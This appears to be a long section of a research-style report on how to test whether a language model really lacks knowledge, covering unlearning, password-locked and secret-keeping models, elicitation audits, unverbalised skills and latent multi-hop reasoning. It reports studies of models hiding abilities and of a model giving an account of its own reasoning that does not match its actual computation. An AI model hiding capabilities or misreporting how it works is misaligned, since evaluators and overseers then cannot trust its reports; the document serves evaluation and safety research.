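Deeb and Roger deal with this problem by testing the model on different facts from those in the fine-tuning data. They were studying unlearning, which evaluators had mostly judged by a model's answers. When a model stops giving the "removed" answers, that shows only that elicitation failed, not that the information is gone.

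In one study, researchers took facts that Llama 3 already knew, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts give almost no information about one another. For instance, learning the dates of other events does not help determine whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model gets that question right after the fine-tuning, the answer probably remained in its weights after unlearning.

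They tried three unlearning methods, at strengths that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. In every case, the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model scored 88% of that, or about 70%, the unlearned model would still have recovered about 83% of the accuracy above guessing.

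As a check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and taught some of those birth years to a model that had never seen any of them. The model's best score on the remaining people was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so learning some birth years taught it little about the others. The check is less conclusive for the real facts, because whether they are independent of one another is a matter of judgement. A fully matching control would need a model that had never learned about those events.

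The laboratory could use the same design, excluding from the fine-tuning data only facts that help with the test questions, rather than all psychology as in its draft claim. It should also give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model trained without data on people. Suppose the materials model scored 45% on the test questions and the comparison model scored 30%. The fine-tuning alone could explain the 30%, and the other 15 points would suggest that the materials model knew something about people before fine-tuning.

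Facts about psychology will be harder to divide than dates, because knowing one can help someone guess another. For example, someone who learns that people remember the first items on a list better than the middle ones can make a good guess about the last items. Skills are harder still to divide, and Deeb and Roger say that their method would not suit testing whether a model had forgotten how to program.

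### When unlearning leaves traces

Even this stronger test cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning quickly restored it to 83%. They were unsure how far this result would apply to knowledge hidden less artificially.

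Unlearning may also remove a fact but leave others from which the model can deduce it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships, where a model that has lost the name of someone's aunt might still work it out from facts about other relatives. Preventing the model from deducing one fact could require removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods tested did this well while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact.

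Some unlearning methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten material, and the refusals can give information away. If a medical assistant refuses only when a question links one particular patient with HIV treatment, the refusal reveals that link. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) swapped different names into ordinary questions that the model still answered and looked for unusual refusals. Without access to the weights, they identified with 100% accuracy who or what the model had been made to forget, and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions.

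The attack recovers the questions but not the answers, so it does not show that the removed facts are still in the weights. However, a model that refuses one set of questions and answers similar ones must still contain information that distinguishes the two sets. It would therefore be wrong to say the materials model "knows nothing of human psychology" if a developer had used this kind of unlearning on it and it refused questions about reviewers while answering questions about furnaces.

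### From planted secrets to knowledge that is hard to reach

The experiments with passwords and secret words are only a partial guide to any psychology the materials model knows, because nobody trained that model to hide anything. It would have learned the psychology from instrument manuals, referee reports and other scattered text, and its training may rarely have required it to use that knowledge.

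A password-locked model follows a simple rule of answering well if the password is present and badly if it is not. Fine-tuning has to undo only that rule, which may be why one demonstration can be enough. The researchers had also trained these models to be good at the task shortly before locking them, so the ability may have been unusually easy to recover. Scattered knowledge about people has no single rule to undo and might need many more demonstrations to elicit.

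The way researchers create the lock also affects how hard it is to remove. In a small experiment with artificial functions, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models with the lock from the beginning instead of adding it afterwards. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, although the total was still small. In a related result on unlearning, two of the three methods Deeb and Roger tested seemed to remove invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, but left most of the facts from its original training recoverable. Tests on recently added knowledge can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

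In another respect, the planted secrets are harder to find than natural knowledge, because Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to resist direct questions. The laboratory's model has had no such training, so a plain question or a better wording may be enough to elicit what it knows, as it was with text-davinci-002.

A method's failures on planted knowledge are therefore more informative than its successes. If a method misses a planted ability, the laboratory should give little weight to its failure to find anything in the materials model. Finding the planted ability is weaker evidence about the method, because that ability may be easier to find than one the materials model might have.

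### How well published failures were elicited

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks its researchers to correct obvious failures, use tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record negative results in a standard format. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation would have.

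Academic papers often fall well short of this. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and early 2026. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text it could check, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. That setting can nearly double a score, as it did for OpenAI's downloadable model. Only 18.4% of papers reported when the test took place.

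Many papers also tested models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, or about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the abstracts still stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

Small shortcomings in a test can compound. The audit gives an example with nine aspects of a test, such as the choice of model, the tools and the reasoning setting. If a shortcoming in each removes 10% of the remaining ability, 0.9⁹, or 39%, is left. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but the audit notes that they interact in practice.

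The audit covers evaluations of every kind, and its planned test found no statistically significant difference between positive and negative findings. It also reran no experiments, so it doesn't show how many reported failures would disappear under better elicitation. But poor elicitation weakens a negative finding more than a positive one, because a success still counts even if the prompt was careless. Before a developer cites a published failure to support a restriction claim, it should find out which model the researchers tested, what prompts and settings they used, and how many attempts they allowed. If the paper doesn't give those details, the developer has to run the test again.

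## Testing for skills that a model uses but cannot describe

When the materials model is asked about psychology, the laboratory is testing for knowledge that the model can put into words. People can do many things that they can't describe, and some experiments suggest that AI models can too. To find such knowledge, a tester has to give the model tasks that require it and measure how well the model does.

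### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. Knowing that bishops move diagonally is an example of the first, and knowing how to play chess is an example of the second. Ryle argued that the ability to play does not consist of knowing such facts. A boy could pick up chess by watching other people's games and follow the rules without being able to state them. Michael Polanyi similarly wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

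Brain damage can also impair one of the two kinds of knowledge while sparing the other. In 1980, the psychologists Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words as quickly as people without amnesia and kept the skill for at least three months, although they had little memory of the practice. Timing these patients' reading would reveal a skill that an examiner would miss by only asking them what they had learned.

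Language models are built very differently from brains, so this does not show that their knowledge divides in the same way. Showing that requires evidence from the models themselves.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, works out sums such as 36 + 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from simpler parts called features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed how the features affected one another to produce the answer.

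The model used two routes at the same time. In one, which estimated the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which used only the last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results pointed to 95, which was the model's answer.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes another addition mechanism that solves several smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10 (0, 4 and 4), which together help to identify 14.

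When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it doesn't match either of the routes the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process that didn't have to follow those explanations.

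The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and their copy of the model is imperfect. But if the account of this sum is right, the model gave the correct answer and then described a method it did not use instead of the one it did. A similar statement from the materials model, such as that it orders explanations purely by how well the evidence supports them, would therefore be weak evidence of how it orders them.

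### Chess concepts from a system without language

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, but it has no language, so it cannot answer questions about chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and to teach them to grandmasters.

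AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with inferior ones that it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity that satisfied

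*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step *t* of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of a rejected one. The chosen continuation therefore had to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet this condition, so they took the simplest one, whose entries had the smallest total size. Each direction they found this way was a candidate concept.

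They then checked whether another player could learn the concept. The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered. After training on some of these positions, it improved on others it had not seen, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers also discarded concepts they could describe just as well using the network's activity on human games.

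Finally, four grandmasters each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the defence around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

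The study was small. Going by the percentages, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the improvement. The evidence from the student network is better controlled, because the researchers compared concept positions with random ones.

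The study also shows that no list of test questions can cover ideas that people have not yet described. A tester who asked about every principle in the chess textbooks would still have missed an idea that no textbook contains. If the materials model had learned a pattern in reviewers' behaviour that psychologists have never described, the laboratory's 500 psychology questions would also miss it.

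### What a language model can put into words

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer questions about what it is doing, but only part of its internal activity seems to feed into those answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for that part in several Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how small changes in the model's internal activity affect its tendency to say that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to find what makes the model ready to say a word whatever the context. This gave one direction in the model's activity for each token. They use "J-space" to mean the part of the activity at any moment that a few of these directions can account for.

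The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it largely determines what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced its internal representation of that item with that of another item. On average, 6% to 7% of a representation lay in the J-space. Replacing only that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did so in 5%, and in none once the researchers stopped the new item from re-entering the J-space.

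The model can use information that is outside the J-space. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. The researchers tried replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties, and the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear in the J-space. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

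Another experiment changed the model's reports with little effect on its skill. After reading a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it, and could continue the passage. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model now identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the replacement changed nearly all the reports but had little effect on the writing. Anyone relying on the model's reports would have misjudged its skill, as with the patients who could read mirror writing.

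These experiments show that a model can use information without having it ready to report, and that its report can be wrong while the skill is intact. They don't show that the model has knowledge it can never report, because it could state the line length as soon as someone asked.

The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so an idea that takes several words may not show up clearly. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. So if the laboratory looked there for words about readers and found none, the materials model might still be using information about them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report changed partly in response to their questions, although this is not the same as repeating the experiments.

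### When models do describe their own behaviour

Models can sometimes describe a behaviour that they have only learned to perform. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, without describing it. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices said they were inclined to take risks.

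In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. They conclude that a model has some access to information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

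This ability is unreliable. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. "Pangolin" always replied in German, "Albatross" gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" favoured words beginning with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these replies. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have already answered several questions in one chatbot's style, and asked for its name and how it behaved.

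Only GPT-4o identified a chatbot by name, and the only one it identified was Pangolin. After seeing replies full of words that began with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no examples. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at giving the name, but they could see the examples, so they could have described it without using their training on the chatbots.

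A model may be better at describing its output than at describing how it produces that output. Its training data has many words for taking risks or writing in German, but few for estimating a sum and finding its last digit in parallel. If so, the materials model might correctly report that it puts short explanations first but be unable to report that it does so because readers like them.

The laboratory should still ask the model about itself, since an accurate account of what readers prefer would count against the restriction claim.

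### Comparing performance with a baseline

A better test gives the model a task that the knowledge makes easier, without asking for the knowledge directly, and compares its performance with that of a model that lacks the knowledge. Schut and colleagues did this when they measured a student model's play before and after teaching it a concept. The laboratory can't remove psychology from the materials model and then restore it, so it has to use the comparison model trained without data on people.

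Suppose the materials model answers every question about readers by saying it has no information about them. Its reports often give two possible explanations for a result, such as why a steel sample cracked, and the laboratory wants to know whether the order of the explanations reflects what readers like. It collects 400 pairs of explanations and asks engineers which explanation in each pair they would rather read first. Both models then write reports that contain these pairs.

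Readers may want to see the most likely explanation first, and a model with knowledge of only materials science might put it first too. The laboratory should therefore use pairs in which the evidence supports both explanations equally well. It should also check that the two models are equally good at materials science, because otherwise the better one could match readers more often for that reason alone.

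The materials model puts the readers' preferred explanation first in 272 of the 400 pairs, or 68%. The comparison model does so in 208, or 52%, which is close to the 50% expected from a random order. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the 16-point difference is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 400 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 400) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 points. The difference is nearly five times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Something that the materials model learned makes its reports fit readers' preferences, although it says that it knows nothing about readers.

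If both models had scored about 52%, the laboratory would have learned only that the materials model did not use such knowledge in this task. The model might have had no reason to use it. The laboratory could then repeat the test, telling the model in the prompt that readers will score the report but not what they like.

### Knowledge about readers or a rule about length

The materials model's developer might object that a score of 68% does not show knowledge of people. Suppose readers preferred the shorter explanation in 300 of the 400 pairs. A program that always put the shorter one first would score 75% without any knowledge of readers. The materials model could have picked up a similar habit from technical papers, whose authors often begin with the simpler explanation.

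The laboratory can test this objection on pairs for which the two readings predict different results. It could collect 200 new pairs in which readers prefer the longer explanation, perhaps because it starts from a measurement they recognise. A model that strictly followed the length rule would get none of these right, and a model with no relevant information would get about half. If the materials model got 124 right, or 62%, the length rule could not explain its score. However, the model might be following another rule about the text, such as putting explanations with familiar terms first.

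The laboratory can exclude all such rules at once by changing only the readers. Suppose a survey finds that machine operators want the cause they can check themselves to come first, while academic referees want the more general cause first. The laboratory gives the model the same two explanations twice, once for a report to operators and once for one to referees, without mentioning what either group prefers. A rule that depends only on the explanations must give the same order both times. If the model usually reverses the order to suit the readers, it must be using some information about who they are.

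An association between the word "referee" and general causes is information about referees, so it counts as knowledge under the permissive definition that suits a restriction claim, even if the developer objects that the model has learned nothing more. How far the knowledge extends remains uncertain. A model with only this one association would do no better than the comparison model at predicting which reports referees will send back with questions, or which figure they will look at first, while a model with broader knowledge of referees would do better on several such tasks.

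Internal experiments can help show whether a model uses one piece of information for many purposes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore did more than respond to the wording of arithmetic questions.

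Gurnee and colleagues tested this more widely by replacing one country, month, animal or number with another in the J-space and asking the model several questions about it. After they replaced France with China, for example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The model gave the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger replacement. Similar results for "referee" in the materials model would be good evidence that it has knowledge it can use flexibly. But many replacements failed even for familiar concepts, so a failed one for "referee" would be only weak evidence that the model lacks such knowledge.

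The laboratory's restriction claim determines whether it needs to separate a shallow rule from broader knowledge. A simple length rule could be enough to undermine the claim that reviewers provide an independent check on the model's work, because a habit that happens to please reviewers can win approval for a bad design even if the model knows nothing about them. The difference matters much more for the claim that the model could not manipulate people, because a length rule would be of little use where length makes no difference.

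## Testing whether a model can combine facts it learned separately

A laboratory could ask the materials model about every fact in its training data, one at a time, and still not find out what the model can infer by combining two of them. Suppose the model learned from one document that reports on turbine blades go to the Hamburg office, and from an old filing record that the Hamburg office sends back any report longer than ten pages. The laboratory has classed both as administrative facts, so neither counts against its claim about psychology. But a model that combines them can infer that a turbine-blade report must be no longer than ten pages to get past its reviewers.

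Researchers study this ability with two-hop questions, which require joining two facts through a middle term that the question doesn't state. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The first hop goes from the inventor Nikola Tesla to his age at death, 86, and the second goes from 86 to radon, the element with that atomic number. A model might know both facts and still fail to answer the combined question.

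If the model is allowed to write out its steps, it can write "86" and then answer a simple question about that number. Most of the tests in this section forbid this and ask for the answer immediately, so the model has to use latent reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves no written steps.

### Why the middle term can arrive too late

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Within one pass, a result from layer 20 cannot go back to layer 10. So for the Tesla question, earlier layers have to produce 86 and later layers have to use it to find radon. If the model reaches 86 only in layer 20 but looks up elements in layer 10, it has both facts but can't combine them in that pass. Writing "86" solves this problem because the number then enters at the bottom of the stack on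 the next pass.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this account by supplying the middle term at different layers. For questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", Shi replaced the model's internal activity at the end of the phrase describing the country with its activity when reading the country's name in a neutral sentence. In the early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B), this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the replacement achieved most of the possible gain. Replacing the activity in the late layers did not help.

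Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that models do not resolve the hops of longer questions in order from lower layers to higher ones, contrary to the simplest version of this picture. They took questions of two to four hops that two models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, had answered correctly. They copied the activity from each layer into a separate prompt and noted which names the model then produced. On two-hop questions, the order was as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, they could read the final answer at the last word of the question from about layer 4 on average, but could not read the first middle term at the subject's name until between layers 5 and 6.

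If the model worked through the steps in strict order, it couldn't reach the last step before the first. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant ones. An answer that appears so early may be closer to a good guess than to a finished deduction. The method is also noisy in early layers, although this result held up when they tried to filter out the noise. Finding no middle term in the early layers doesn't show that the model can't answer a longer question.

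### Combining two facts or remembering the answer

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two facts are that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, but a model could answer correctly just because her name often appears near the country's name. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to such shortcuts.

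A stricter set of 7,232 questions included only those whose first and last terms never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The set also excluded questions with easily guessed answers, and a model was scored only on questions where it knew both facts. Of the 41 models tested, the best combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

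A remembered answer counts as knowledge for a restriction claim, so the laboratory should not discard successes that might be due to shortcuts. Excluding shortcuts helps test whether the model can also work out answers that nobody has written down.

### When invented facts combine

Invented facts rule out shortcuts more thoroughly, because they cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in a separate document. To teach the models the task, the training data also included questions that combined two facts, with answers, about 450 other sets of names. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When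 they had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

Layer order alone could not explain the failure. If facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. The researchers also trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed.

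In other set-ups, however, Llama 3 8B could answer some joined questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming the language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the joined questions correctly, roughly a third of what it could have scored by joining every pair it knew.

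Researchers who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that these models can't combine separately learned facts at all. Balesni and colleagues warn that such failures may come from an artificial setup.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts to explain when models fail to combine what they know. The models learned to combine two facts only if the second had already served as the second step of another two-step question in training. If they had seen it only on its own, they failed however long they were trained. The researchers think the upper layers had learned to put that fact into words but not to look it up using the answer to the first step. Extra training of the upper layers on single facts alone substantially improved the results, as did a design that runs the text through the same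 layers twice.

This might explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Many training texts have probably mentioned Scala's creator while referring to Scala indirectly, but a training text could have mentioned Hay's birthplace while referring to Hay indirectly only by accident.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, make the stronger claim that a model can't join facts about a person unless its training data included text that joined facts about that person. Their models learned short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but almost none that required joining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. When the training data also included text that joined facts about some of the people, accuracy on new questions about those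 people rose to as much as 76%. It stayed at 1–2% for people who never appeared in such text.

The evidence for that conclusion comes from models with at most 774 million parameters, trained on invented biographies. Llama 3 combined facts about invented people without having seen any text that combined facts about them, so a model can't need such text for every person a question mentions. Zhang and colleagues found a narrower condition, which concerns only the second fact and is consistent with both results.

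A model that fails for this kind of reason may still be close to succeeding. In another experiment, Shi fine-tuned three models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked 213 questions that used the changed fact as a first step. After ordinary fine-tuning, each model got about 30% right. Shi then added a term to the training objective that made the model's activity on "the country of citizenship of" that person resemble its activity on the country's name. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, although the training data contained no questions that combined facts. The original models had scored 51–54% on the same chains of questions with the facts they already knew. The result comes from a single-author preprint and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, much of the earlier failure came from how fine-tuning stored the new facts, since the models could already use such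 facts in a second step.

### Results from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. One task asked for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, which requires both recalling the capital and knowing how it is spelled. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek got 61% right and Kimi 69%. Adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, was harder, and they scored 21% and 27%.

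The researchers then put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information, but the model can compute something at each one. Scores on the letter task rose to 70% and 75%, and DeepSeek's score on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%.

Brauer and colleagues also describe tests by Greenblatt in which filler helped commercial models. Counting to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. An earlier study had found that dots did not help commercial models. A tester who relied on that study and left out the filler would have measured only about half the accuracy that Gemini 3 Pro could reach with it.

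Large models trained on a lot of data can still fail to combine facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens and gave them all the facts in the prompt. Each prompt contained three statements of people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. The best models scored only about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

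Allen-Zhu tested these models without the further training that developers usually do before release. He recommends including reasoning examples in the training data from an early stage. If developers follow this advice, later models of the same size may pass a test that these models failed.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In the experiments described so far, the training data stated both facts. A model can also infer a fact that no training document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the documents that support the inference are not in the prompt.

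The best-known example comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and several such circles cross near only one place, in this case Paris. No training document named the city or described it in any other way. When asked which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. They could also build on the inference, giving the correct local food an average probability of 57% when choosing among foods of neighbouring countries.

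The paper had five tasks:

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from an unnamed city to a known one | Which city it was | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of flipping a particular coin | How biased the coin was | Accuracy was low, but the model's probabilities showed whether it had trained on a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs |
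| Functions | An input to a hidden rule and its output | The rule, such as "add 14" | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules, out of five, were in use | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, was odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80% |

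The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on every task and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. So the materials model might infer nothing from a page of hints about its reviewers in its prompt, even if it had inferred a good deal from thousands of similar hints in training.

The experiments made inference easier than usual. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city and no unrelated text, whereas ordinary training data scatters hints among a great deal of irrelevant text. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt. The researchers judged that the models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. In the chatbot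 experiment described earlier, Imran and colleagues also found the ability only in the larger of their two models.

Later work found that such inferences can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it lived in the 19th century.

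The inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five models and argue that true and false inferences come from the same process of linking things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A model can therefore combine its facts and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the Hamburg office's records show that it returned most long reports, but only because they arrived late. The materials model might infer that the office dislikes long reports. It would get the question about the office's reasons wrong, but might still start writing shorter reports to suit the office's reviewers.

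Even if the laboratory removes every document that states a fact, the model may still be able to infer it from hints in the remaining documents.

### Counting the combinations and choosing which to test

Suppose the materials model knows 10,000 facts, and each leads on to five others. The number of chains with *k* hops is then

10,000 × 5*ᵏ*⁻¹

This gives 50,000 two-hop and 250,000 three-hop combinations. A laboratory that tested all 10,000 facts separately would cover about 3% of the questions with up to three hops. It would also need to try several wordings of each question, with and without filler.

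The same growth makes it harder for models to learn to combine facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on invented relationships such as who taught whom. In their larger dataset, the model needed 10 times as many training questions to learn three-hop questions as two-hop ones, and 100 times as many to learn four-hop questions. But when the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, it needed no more training questions than for two-hop ones, so the difficulty came mainly from the number of different kinds of combination. A model is therefore more likely to combine facts successfully in ways that appear often in its training data, and the laboratory should include those in its tests.

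With enough training, even this small model answered four-hop questions with 100% accuracy. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on how long a computation a network can do without writing anything down. Such a limit might rule out very long chains, but the GPT-2 result suggests it would not rule out two or three hops in a much deeper modern model.

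The laboratory can't test every combination, so it has to sample, and a simple random sample could miss the model's strengths. Of the 7,232 questions that Yang and colleagues assembled, 6,975 have a year as the middle term and only 166 have a country. A model that answered 80% of the country questions and 6% of the rest would score just under 8% overall. A random sample of 100 would contain about two country questions, too few to show that the model does well on them.

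The laboratory should therefore group the combinations by the type of middle term and the relations on either side of it, and test the same number from each group. If a model can answer 5% of the questions in a group, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it answers. With 40 groups, that makes 2,400 two-hop questions, which is a practical number to test. The laboratory should also test every combination it can identify whose answer would directly contradict the restriction claim, however rare that kind of combination is.

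Before asking a question that requires combining two facts, the laboratory should check that the model knows each fact separately. Otherwise, a failure is not evidence that the model can't combine them. The laboratory should also ask the same question about other subjects. If the model answers "ten pages" for every office, its correct answer about Hamburg is not evidence that it combined two facts.

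For three-hop questions, the laboratory could begin with chains whose two-hop parts the model can already answer. It should also include randomly chosen chains, because the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't have to solve a long question one step at a time.

### How long a failure to combine remains valid

Suppose the materials model answers all the single-fact questions and none of the 2,400 joined ones. A row of dots or further training on a document that mentions two of the facts together might change that result. The next version of the model might also be better at combining facts, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test for each version.

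A developer that relies on this result also makes a weaker claim than one whose model lacks the facts. Its model has the facts needed for the answer and lacks only a way to combine them, which it would be able to do if someone let it write down the middle term.

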